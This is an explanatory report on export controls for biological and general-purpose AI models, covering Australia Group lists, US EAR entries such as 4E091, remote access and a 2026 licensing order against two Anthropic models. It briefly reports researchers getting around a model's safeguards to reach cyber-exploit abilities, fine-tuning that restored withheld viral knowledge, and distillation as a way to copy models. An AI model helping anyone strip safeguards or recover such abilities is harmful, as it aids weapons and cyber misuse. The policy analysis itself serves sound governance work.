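# Export controls on biological AI models and the role of the Australia Group

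## Biological AI models and export controls: the basics

An export control requires people to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. Governments control exports of weapons and of dual-use items, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. In biology, dual-use items include dangerous pathogens, large fermenters and the related know-how. Many supplier states coordinate their biological controls through the Australia Group, an informal group of 42 states and the European Union. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the group's lists as de facto international standards.

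AI models are a newer kind of dual-use item. Some design proteins or stretches of DNA, and others give laboratory advice that used to require an experienced colleague. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that researchers have used two design models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the resulting viruses proved viable in the laboratory. It also reports that no published study has yet taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental proof. The policy question is whether export controls could cover only the few models that might one day help someone make a biological weapon.

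Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND (2026), distinguishes three ways a model might help an attacker. It might lower the barriers to acquiring a biological weapon, help someone evade the checks on buying the necessary materials, or help design an agent that does not exist in nature. Roughly speaking, people associate the first risk with chatbots and the last with models that produce biological sequences. These are different pieces of software, often with different makers.

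### Two kinds of model

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as DNA, RNA and protein sequences or the structures that proteins fold into. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. A biochemist studying an enzyme usually knows its sequence but wants to know its structure, which determines what the enzyme can bind. She can use AlphaFold's prediction to plan her next experiment instead of first spending months determining the structure in the lab.

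Other biological models generate new sequences. Chan and colleagues describe ESM3, which produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. Much of the policy literature calls such models "biological design tools". *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for systems trained on biological data that can help design new proteins or other biological agents.

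General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text and code. They can explain a paper, write analysis software or suggest why an experiment failed, and users don't need to put their questions in a special format. One example of everyday use is CRISPR-GPT, a gene-editing assistant built on a model of this kind. A researcher describes the edit they want to make, and the system helps plan the experiment, design the guide RNA (the short molecule that leads the editing enzyme to the right spot) and write the protocol. Junior researchers have used it to carry out successful experiments.

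For export controls, the main differences between biological and general-purpose AI models are who makes them and how much they cost to train. Moulange and colleagues compared RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model that took four weeks to train on eight graphics chips, with GPT-4, then the most capable general-purpose model. They estimated that RoseTTAFold cost about $10,000 to train and cited a reported cost of about $63 million for GPT-4. These figures date from 2023, and developers have since built much larger biological models, but general-purpose models still come mostly from a handful of large companies, while biological models come mostly from academic groups and start-ups in many countries. A narrow control would have to single out a few tools from a large number; Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries.

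The two kinds of model are also getting harder to separate. General-purpose models can now plan a task, run other software, including biological models, and act on the results. Claude has designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) that later worked in laboratory tests. A researcher may therefore get the benefit of a specialised tool by typing plain English, so a control on one kind of model would have to take some account of the other.

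### Weights, and access without weights

Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are accurate. RoseTTAFold has about 130 million weights. They fit in a file, which anyone who has it can copy. Anyone with the weights and the matching code can run the model on their own machines without further contact with the developer, and can change its behaviour by training it further on new data.

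A developer can let people use a model without giving them the weights. Moulange and colleagues list several ways of making a biological model available: posting the weights, putting the model on a hosting platform, offering an interface through which users send queries, or publishing a database of its predictions. When a user sends queries over the internet, the model runs on computers that the developer or a hosting company controls, and the user receives answers but not the weights. The operator can screen requests, keep records, refuse certain topics and close accounts.

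Once someone downloads a model, its developer can no longer use any of these measures. Evo 2's developers, for example, left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data as a precaution. Other researchers later trained the model further on the kind of data that had been left out and recovered some of the missing ability, though Chan and colleagues call the result modest.

Open release is common in biology. In a detailed assessment of 57 leading biological tools, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The most capable American general-purpose models, on the other hand, are mostly available only as a service. A service can stop, and in June 2026 one did. The Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before it made its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 available to any foreign person. Anthropic said that it could not separate foreign users from the rest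 at short notice, and switched the models off for everyone. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, as the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts. No government can do the same to a file that thousands of people already have on their disks. (Whether access to a hosted model is an export in the first place is a separate legal matter. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls the department's view that it is "novel".)

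### How an export control works

Export controls usually start with a list that describes items by technical parameters, so that manufacturers can check whether their products are covered. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with a total internal volume of 20 litres or more. It also covers machines designed to make continuous strands of DNA or RNA longer than 0.5 kilobases (500 letters), along with certain software for those machines. Some entries also have an upper limit. For example, the list covers freeze-dryers that can handle at least 10 kg but less than 1,000 kg of ice in 24 hours. Any such limit leaves out items that fall just outside it. A 19-litre fermenter is not on the list, and the group's experts propose only that governments alert industry to smaller fermenters, with particular attention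 to bulk orders.

Lawyers call this a list-based control. The United States introduced one for AI models in January 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, added an entry for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026 removes the entry, after earlier statements that the government would not enforce the framework it belonged to.

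Australia Group participants put the common lists into their own national law. The United States does this through the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Exporters must find the right number for their product, either by classifying it themselves or by asking BIS for an official classification. A product that falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

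Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on the entry, the destination and the recipient. For example, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that exporters need no licence to send certain kinds of biological know-how to Australia Group countries. Exporters who do need a licence apply to BIS and wait a month or more, according to the same paper, although BIS can also issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to the same named parties.

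Because no list can anticipate everything, there is also a catch-all control, which depends on an item's use rather than its technical description. BIS's *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* requires a licence to export any item subject to the regulations, even an ordinary laptop, if the exporter knows it will be used to design, develop, produce or stockpile chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. BIS can also tell an exporter that a particular shipment needs a licence because the risk of such use is unacceptable. None of the usual licence exceptions apply. Officials refuse a licence if the export would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon. Among other factors, they consider the recipient country's non-proliferation record and any guarantees against misuse.

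Unless BIS steps in, the catch-all applies only when the exporter knows about the weapons use, and a developer who sends a model to strangers will rarely know of any such use. A list entry can cover these cases because it applies whatever the exporter knows about the recipient's plans.

Violating either kind of control can lead to civil and criminal penalties. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and BIS adjusts the fixed sum every year for inflation. If developers give a model away, the transaction value is zero, so the fixed sum would apply. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*. BIS can also bar an offender from taking part in exports, and other firms then break the law if they join that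 offender in an export deal. For a university laboratory, an export ban might be the most serious of the three penalties.

### The same weights, sent to three places

An export control differs from a domestic release rule, which here means a rule that sets conditions on giving a model to anyone at all. Such a rule might require the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities first. For example, suppose a laboratory in Boston has trained a biological model whose weights match an entry on the control list.

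A scientist at the laboratory first sends the weights to a colleague across the river in Cambridge. If the colleague is American, this is not an export. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of the regulations, expressly excludes transfers of technology or software within the United States to someone who is not a foreign person. If the colleague is a Canadian on a visiting fellowship, the transfer may be a "deemed export", because releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so whether it applies depends partly on whether weights are classed as technology, source code or object code. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports* guidance, the rule also does not apply to permanent residents or people with protected status.

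Next she sends the same file to a collaborator in another country. This is an export in the ordinary sense because the file leaves the United States, so the laboratory has to work out whether the entry requires a licence for that destination.

Suppose she then posts the weights on a public website, where anyone may download and share them. BIS treats unclassified technology and software as "published" once people can get it without restrictions on its further spread, and published material is not subject to the regulations. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a firearm, but none for biology. The Australia Group's list has a similar carve-out for software and technology in the public domain. Sending the weights to one collaborator abroad might therefore need a licence, while posting them for everyone, including that collaborator, would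 not.

A domestic rule requiring the laboratory to test the model before giving anyone the weights would apply equally to the colleague in Cambridge, the collaborator abroad and the public website, regardless of the recipient's nationality. Congress has enacted no broad statute of this kind for AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). The two federal biosecurity policies of 2026 do not fill the gap. The July policy on high-risk research does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. The November policy on DNA synthesis places duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA and on their customers, but not necessarily on model developers. Export controls are appealing partly because the machinery already exists, but it was designed to stop things at a border, and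 people abroad can download a model from a public website.

### The case for a narrow control

A narrow control, in the sense that matters here, would require a licence for transfers of a short list of models and leave every other model free. The argument for it has six premises:

1. Some AI models give a person material help towards a biological weapon, beyond what that person could manage without them.
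2. An exporter can tell, before a transfer, whether a given model is one of these.
3. The law can reach the ways in which people transfer such models or give others the use of them.
4. Nothing comparable is freely available from sources that the control does not cover.
5. Enough of the states that supply such models adopt the same control.
6. The gain in security exceeds the cost to research, including research on the safety of the models themselves.

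Most of these premises follow from how export controls work. An exporter who must classify a model needs a measurable property, as the maker of a fermenter has its capacity in litres. A licence requirement achieves little if the recipient can lawfully get the model by another route or can get an equivalent elsewhere.

The premises also depend on one another. Each supplier state that joins leaves fewer sources outside the control, so wider membership could make models harder to get elsewhere, except where the weights are already public. Other fixes have drawbacks. For example, a broader list entry would be less likely to miss a dangerous model, but it would also subject a larger number of harmless models, and the people who work with them, to licensing.

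## What export law already covers: pathogens, know-how, software and model weights

A licence requirement has to attach to some item. For a biological AI model, that item could be the file of weights, the working model (the weights together with the code that runs them), or a single answer, such as a protein sequence or a piece of laboratory advice. American export law sorts items into categories much older than any of these, and it can classify the same model quite differently depending on which of the three is transferred.

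The letter in the middle of an ECCN shows what type of item the entry covers. A and B stand for equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, which here means know-how.

### Pathogens and equipment

Entry 1C351 lists human and animal pathogens and toxins by name. Entry 1C353 covers certain genetic elements (stretches of DNA or RNA) and modified organisms that carry genes from the listed agents. Both entries deal with physical material, so they do not cover a model's weights, the working model or its answers. A genetic sequence on a screen becomes a genetic element only when someone makes the molecule.

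The equipment entries do not cover models either, because a model is not a machine. The entry that comes closest to a biological design model is 2D352, which covers software designed for the listed DNA synthesisers that can both design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. Evo 2 can propose a sequence, but its developers did not design it for any particular synthesiser and it does not run one. If a manufacturer built a similar model into its synthesiser's control software, the combined product might well fall under the entry.

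### Software, technology and the word "required"

The regulations define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. A working model fits this definition reasonably well, but weights alone fit it less well because they are numbers that a program uses, not instructions. This distinction has limited effect because each software entry covers only software for a listed machine or function. A biological model that matches none of these entries is classified as EAR99.

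Technology is information, in any form including speech, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Entry 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing the listed pathogens and toxins, but only if that technology is "required". The regulations define this as "peculiarly responsible" for the features that put the item on the list.

The regulations give a numerical example of "required" technology. Suppose the list covers a product that runs at 400 megahertz or faster. A manufacturer using techniques A, B and C can reach only 399 megahertz, but adding D and E makes 400 possible. Only D and E are required technology, even though nobody could make the product without A, B and C. Similarly, know-how that works equally well for a 19-litre fermenter is not "required" for a 20-litre one.

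The test is harder to apply to pathogens because they have no numerical performance threshold, such as a frequency in megahertz. General skill in growing bacteria is not peculiar to a listed agent, since students need it for harmless strains too, but unpublished know-how that matters only for producing a listed agent probably is. Many documents fall between these two cases, and the exporter has to judge each one.

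Model weights are hard to classify as technology under this test. A protein design model has learned patterns that apply to proteins in general, and almost none of the proteins it can help design are on any control list. To call the weights required technology, an official would have to identify the portion peculiarly responsible for a listed agent, and nobody can pick that portion out of several billion numbers. The argument would be easier to make for a model trained solely to produce a listed toxin. It is hardest to make for a model like Evo 2, whose developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data.

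The technology entries depend on the lists of agents, so they do not control know-how about an unlisted agent. Entry 1C353 closes part of this gap because it covers some modified forms of listed agents. Only the catch-all control applies to a wholly new agent.

### When the answer is the export

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, has suggested that a model's outputs may themselves be controlled technology. The definition of technology gives this some support, because it depends on what the information is for, not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. An American scientist who emailed a foreign colleague an unpublished method required for producing a listed toxin would be exporting technology, and it is hard to see why the same method would not count as technology if a chatbot on an American server sent it to that colleague.

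On this view, the government would not need a new list entry to control the most worrying uses of a hosted model. The control would be very narrow, covering neither the weights nor harmless answers. Whether an answer needed a licence would depend on its destination, as it does for human know-how. An answer that could go to Germany, an Australia Group member, without a licence might need one for Brazil, which is not a member.

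Working out who must do what is difficult. A company that serves millions of users does not read each answer before sending it, and it could not realistically ask BIS to classify them one by one. It would have to block whole topics or train the model to refuse, which the larger developers already do for their own reasons. Much of what a model writes about biology restates published papers, and published information falls outside the regulations. It is much less clear whether a new combination of published facts counts as published, as when a model might assemble in one answer what a reader could otherwise find only in forty places.

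The suggestion to control outputs also does little about open weights. If someone abroad downloads a model and runs it on a computer in their own country, no American sends them the answer, so there is no export of the answer to license. Control over outputs therefore works best where the model's operator can already refuse the request.

### The arms rules

The State Department runs a stricter system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for items on the US Munitions List. That list includes some biological agents modified to make them more harmful. ITAR also covers "defense services", so an American who helps a foreign person develop a listed item may need approval for the help itself. If a foreign manufacturer builds an ITAR component into a larger product, the component generally stays under American control however small its share of the product, whereas the EAR often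 exempt small shares.

An ordinary biological model does not become a munition because it might be misused. If a defence contractor trained a model on controlled data about munitions-list agents, the model's weights might plausibly count as ITAR technical data, but this reading of the rules would affect few of the models that biologists use.

### The one entry written for weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave model weights their own entry, ECCN 4E091, instead of trying to fit them into older categories. The entry was part of the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also set worldwide licence requirements for advanced AI chips. BIS chose to control weights because outsiders can often copy or reverse-engineer the rest of a model, whereas producing the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of chips and several months. Having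 the weights also makes it easier to remove a model's safeguards.

The "E" in the number means that BIS treated weights as technology, although the same document describes AI models as software programs. Because the entry named weights directly, an exporter did not have to determine whether they were "required" for some other listed item. Whether a model was covered depended on one measurement, subject to several exclusions.

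The entry covered the weights, which it called "parameters", of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters had to count operations from the initial training and any later training, but not from collecting and preparing the data. In BIS's example, a simple model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process one piece of training data and another 4N to adjust the parameters. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations.

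The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters and learned from about nine trillion DNA letters, so the same 6ND estimate comes to roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a fortieth of the threshold. The entry would therefore have missed one of the largest models trained on biological data. Yet BIS had justified the entry partly by the danger that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give non-experts protocols and help with troubleshooting.

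BIS called the number of operations a reasonable proxy for performance, not a direct measure of danger, and promised to consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would have been ineffective. It also reported a consensus among government technical experts that the next generation of models would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities.

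A developer might try to stay under the threshold by having a large model generate data and training a smaller model on it. The entry therefore added operations to the smaller model's count if more than ten percent of its training used unpublished data from a single model. The developer had to include the operations spent generating that data and, if the larger model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train the larger model.

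The entry excluded any model whose weights were published, however large. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for now. It mentioned small research groups that study model safety among the beneficiaries. It also said the government would keep monitoring the risks from open models.

**The fine-tuning allowance.** The entry did not control weights made by further training an open model, even if their owner kept them private, unless the extra training exceeded a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or, if higher, 25 percent of what appears to be the number of operations needed to match the best open model. The drafting is a little unclear about this second number, which the next exclusion also uses.

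BIS described the allowance as a relatively small amount of additional training. It was small for general-purpose models, but 2.5 × 10^25 operations is more than ten times the estimate above for all of Evo 2's training. A company could have taken an open general-purpose model, trained it on biological data at that scale and exported the resulting private model without needing a licence under this entry.

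**Closed models weaker than the best open one.** The entry also excluded a closed model if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable open model. Suppose matching that open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then be exempt, despite being over the basic threshold. The effective threshold would rise as open models improved. To give exporters certainty, BIS had ruled that it would not fall when better methods reduced the operations needed for training.

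The reasoning was that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download. That holds if a model that is better overall is also better in nearly every field. But the rule judged the best open model by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which can hide a large difference in one field. A closed model with a mediocre overall score might be much better than any open model at a particular task in virology. This exclusion could therefore exempt models that a control aimed at biology should cover.

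To make the comparison, developers could rely on any available guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS to classify the model.

American export controls normally apply to American items, but the AI Diffusion Rule also covered some model weights produced outside the United States. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws and policies, contains the full wording. A foreign-made item came under the regulations if it met the description in 4E091 and came from a "complete plant", or a major component of one, that was itself subject to the regulations and listed in the entries for advanced chips and computers. In this case, the plant was a data centre full of controlled chips and the weights were its product. A company in Paris or Dubai that trained a large closed model on such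 chips would have needed to follow American rules when it sent the weights to another country.

Exporters needed a licence to send weights that the entry covered to any destination, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained the weights through a single leak might keep the model's full abilities permanently.

A licence exception let organisations with headquarters in the United States and 18 other places, mostly close allies, hold the weights in most countries if the storage site met certain security standards. One standard required the weights to be on devices that no other organisation used. The 19 places included Taiwan, which is not in the Australia Group, and left out some of the group's members, such as Poland and Switzerland.

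The rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an application or programming interface. BIS wanted to control where the weights were, while letting people around the world use the models.

### Withdrawal before use

Exporters were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, and the storage standards were to follow in January 2026. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but did not remove it from the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, addressed whether the announcement formally repealed the rule. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun the repeal process, and that the framework would stay in the Code until it completed a new rule.

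According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS released that rule on 16 November 2026, and it was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, scheduled for the 19th. Holland & Knight treat it as in force from the 19th. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), dated 30 November, still describes publication as expected, so exporters who need the exact date should check the Register. BIS says in the rule that the framework "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

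The new controls in the November rule concern chips and the data centres that hold them. With 4E091 gone, the Commerce Control List has no entry for any model weights, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic concerned only two named models. 4E091 shows that a government can define weights precisely enough to put them on a list. Its history gives no evidence about how well such an entry works, because no company applied for a licence under a working version of it and no court had to decide what its exclusions meant.

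### How the United States adds an emerging technology

A future entry would probably rely on section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The section requires a standing process, with several departments taking part, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls do not already cover. Officials must take three factors into account:

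- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what effect a control might have on its development in the United States;
- how effective a control would be in limiting its spread abroad.

These factors make it harder to justify controls on biological models. Many of the models come from abroad, many of the American ones are already public, and a control would burden researchers working on defences, among others. The statute still allows a control in such a case, but officials must address these problems. It also calls for public notice and comment. In the meantime, the Commerce Department can impose interim controls, for example by telling a particular company that it needs a licence.

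Once officials have identified a technology, the United States can control it before other countries do, but the Secretary of State must propose it to the relevant multilateral export control regimes. For a biological item, that is normally the Australia Group. If the regime has not listed the technology within three years, the departments may decide whether national security justifies keeping the unilateral control.

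This has worked once for biological software. In November 2020 BIS proposed controlling the DNA synthesiser software described above, which it classed as an emerging technology. The Australia Group agreed to add it in 2021, and BIS put it on the American list that October. This case was relatively easy because the software was for a type of machine that the group already controlled, whereas a stand-alone model isn't tied to any machine.

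### Controlling the instruments that produce the data

In the same week as the weights entry, BIS issued a separate interim rule on laboratory equipment which, unlike the weights entry, mentioned biological design tools. The rule created entry 3A069 for advanced flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of individual cells, and for certain mass spectrometers used to study whole proteins. It also controlled related technology. BIS was concerned that the instruments generate large amounts of high-quality biological data, which people can use to develop AI and biological design tools. The applications it feared included biological weapons and the enhancement of soldiers' performance.

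The rule controlled machines that might supply training data for future models, not the models or data themselves. Instruments are easier to control than files because someone has to ship them and a manufacturer can count them, but the effect is slow and indirect. Many biological models are trained on large public databases, and a laboratory that cannot buy a new cytometer can still download both the databases and the models.

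### The European Union

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, applies directly in all member states. Its Annex I combines the lists of the main multilateral regimes, including the Australia Group, so many of its biological entries closely match the American ones. The annex covers pathogens, toxins, genetic elements, equipment and related know-how, and uses the same idea of "required" technology. It has no entry for the weights of biological models, and the EU never adopted an equivalent of 4E091. A French laboratory that asked whether its protein model was a listed item would usually get the same answer as one in Boston, for much the same reasons.

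The regulation also allows controls on unlisted items. Its catch-all control applies when the authorities inform an exporter that the items may be intended for biological weapons. An exporter who is aware of such an intention must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation. Article 9 allows a member state to control unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism. The Netherlands or Germany could therefore put biological model weights on a national list without waiting for the other member states. Under Article 10, another member state could then require authorisation for exports of the same items if its authorities informed the exporter of a security concern.

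## Whether remote use or open publication of a model is an export

A licence requirement applies only when someone exports the controlled item or does something that the law treats as an export. It is usually clear whether a fermenter has been exported, because the machine has to leave the country. But people in many countries can use a model that stays on a server in the United States, and American law does not clearly settle whether any of them has received an export.

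### Export, release and deemed export

The EAR define an export as a shipment or transmission of goods, software or technology out of the United States in any manner. This includes emailing a file abroad or carrying it there on a laptop.

A release can happen without anything crossing a border. It occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes on either in speech or writing. A visitor who walks past a controlled machine has usually learned nothing about how to build one. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* recounts BIS's 2016 explanation that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is a merely theoretical chance of access.

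A release to a foreign person inside the United States, known as a deemed export, counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A researcher born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. EU law has no general equivalent, but its definition of export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union.

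Sending weights to another country is plainly an export, with an exception for encrypted files. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a rule that storing unclassified technology or source code abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally keep it in a country under an American arms embargo. The export happens when the owner gives someone abroad the means to decrypt the file. If the rule covers weights, a laboratory could keep an encrypted backup in Dublin without a licence, but emailing the password to a colleague there would export them.

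Giving weights to a foreign employee in the United States is harder to classify, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and the Harvard Law Review essay agrees that access to them is probably a release. This seems the better view, since an employee with the file can study and retrain the model. Still, weights resemble object code in that a computer can use them but a person cannot read them.

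Whether access counts as a deemed export also depends on the employee's job. In 2011 BIS advised that a cloud company's foreign technicians may maintain its servers without receiving a deemed export of customers' files. DeButts (2014) notes that their access to any other controlled technology could still require a licence. A hosting company's foreign technician could therefore maintain the servers that hold a laboratory's model weights, while the laboratory's own foreign engineer might need a licence to work with those weights.

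None of this settles whether it is an export when a person abroad asks a model a question and gets an answer. The US government has acted only once on the view that it is.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and took it down on 12 June, as Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* recounts. Earlier that day, the Commerce Department had sent the company an is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single exporter without a published rule. The requirement covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more restricted model, and applied worldwide and to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States.

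The reported concern was cyber capability, not biology. According to press accounts summarised in the law firm Mayer Brown's alert on the order, an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to abilities such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them.

The department's first legal ground was the power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies under section 4817. The second was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the letter also covered people from other countries, such as Norway, and people with no role in intelligence. Nor did the letter explain what military-intelligence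 use the models would serve.

Four members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 18 June to ask about these gaps. In the letter, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and remained in public use.

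If the concern had been biological, the catch-all control on chemical and biological weapons would have been a better basis, because it is not limited to certain countries. Officials would still have had to show that letting someone use a hosted model counts as exporting it.

The order applied to users by nationality, which a company cannot determine from an internet address. A company can use the address to estimate where a user is, but not to tell an American in Lisbon from a Portuguese student there, or to learn that a user in Ohio is on a student visa. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time (The Next Web, 2026), so the export control cut off Americans' access too.

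On 26 June a second letter relaxed the requirement for Mythos 5 by exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said the government had approved use by a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not relax the requirement for Fable 5. The government withdrew the whole directive at the end of June.

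By then Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, had sued the government. It filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* on 23 June, claiming that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Once the directive was lifted, Legion had little left to sue over and voluntarily dropped its claims, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026).

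The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether access is an export. The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model within a day, since Anthropic complied before the argument about authority began, but it does little to establish that such an order is lawful.

### Whether an answer is a release

BIS's past advice is the main obstacle for the Commerce Department in treating remote use of a model as an export. In January 2009, in response to a request from October 2008, BIS advised that providing computing capacity for customers to run programs is a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. If the customer creates controlled data on the provider's computers and then exports it, the customer is the exporter.

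In 2014 BIS advised that software is not exported when people use it online without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user who runs Photoshop on an American server. Under that advice the software is not exported, even though the user can edit pictures just as if it were on their own hard drive.

A chatbot or a hosted protein model works in much the same way. The user never sees the weights or the source code, so it is hard to say that the operator has revealed them. However, the BIS opinions are not binding law for every case. As Latham & Watkins points out, they depend on the facts in each request, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

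The exclusion of object code supports the same conclusion. Giving a foreign person in the United States a complete program in object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct something like the source code from it. Someone who only queries a model receives much less than a complete program.

The department would probably reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it a very large number of questions and training a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign AI companies do this. If enough queries can reproduce most of a model's abilities, remote access might amount to a slow transfer of the model.

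This argument is good for controlling distillation but weaker for treating every prompt as an export. A student who asks one question about enzymes has not obtained a model and could not reconstruct one from the reply. BIS's view that theoretical access is not a release also counts against the argument. The department would have a stronger case for regulating bulk querying, where the volume and pattern of requests suggest that someone is copying the model.

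The department could also argue that each answer a model gives is controlled technology, as Rozenshtein has suggested. An answer clearly reaches the user, so this argument would avoid the question of whether the model itself does. But the June letter required a licence for the models and did not name any listed item that their answers might help someone produce.

The letter may not have been meant to cover remote use. It defined the controlled act partly as "sending or taking" the model abroad by any means, which closely follows the ordinary definition of an export. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from a policy research institute, calls it unclear whether those words include use through a website when no weights are transferred. Anthropic evidently read the letter as covering such use, or at least did not want to risk assuming otherwise.

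Treasury's sanctions programme is another possible way to control remote use. Its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so the American government can regulate a service when it has the right statute. But the sanctions law protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Legion raised this protection in its complaint. The Export Control Reform Act doesn't have the same limit, but it doesn't clearly mention such services either.

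### The bill on remote access

A bill to fill this gap, the *Remote Access Security Act*, passed the U.S. House of Representatives on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would add "remote access" to the activities that the Commerce Department can license. The bill defines this as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an item located elsewhere that is subject to American export jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

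In IAPS's reading, this definition appears to cover hosted AI models. BIS would not have to put a model on the control list first, because most unlisted items are also subject to American jurisdiction. The definition would probably not cover an open-weight model that an American company hosts for foreign users, since published software is outside that jurisdiction. BIS could then require a license for foreign use of a closed protein model but not for foreign use of a more capable open model on the same servers.

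The Senate version, which Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced in December 2025, is much narrower. It covers only items on the control list, only users from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, and only rented computing infrastructure. It also mentions training models that can help design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. A Chinese company that rented controlled chips to train such a model might therefore need permission, but a Chinese scientist who sent a question to an American chatbot would not.

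Supporters of the bill have said it would close a gap in BIS's powers, which makes it harder to argue that BIS already has the authority the bill would grant. A court might not give their statements much weight, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm existing authority. As of mid-November 2026 the bill had not become law, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress ends without passing it.

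### What the November 2026 chip rule changes

In November 2026 BIS restricted one kind of remote access without waiting for the bill. Under the rule, which BIS says it published on the 19th, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

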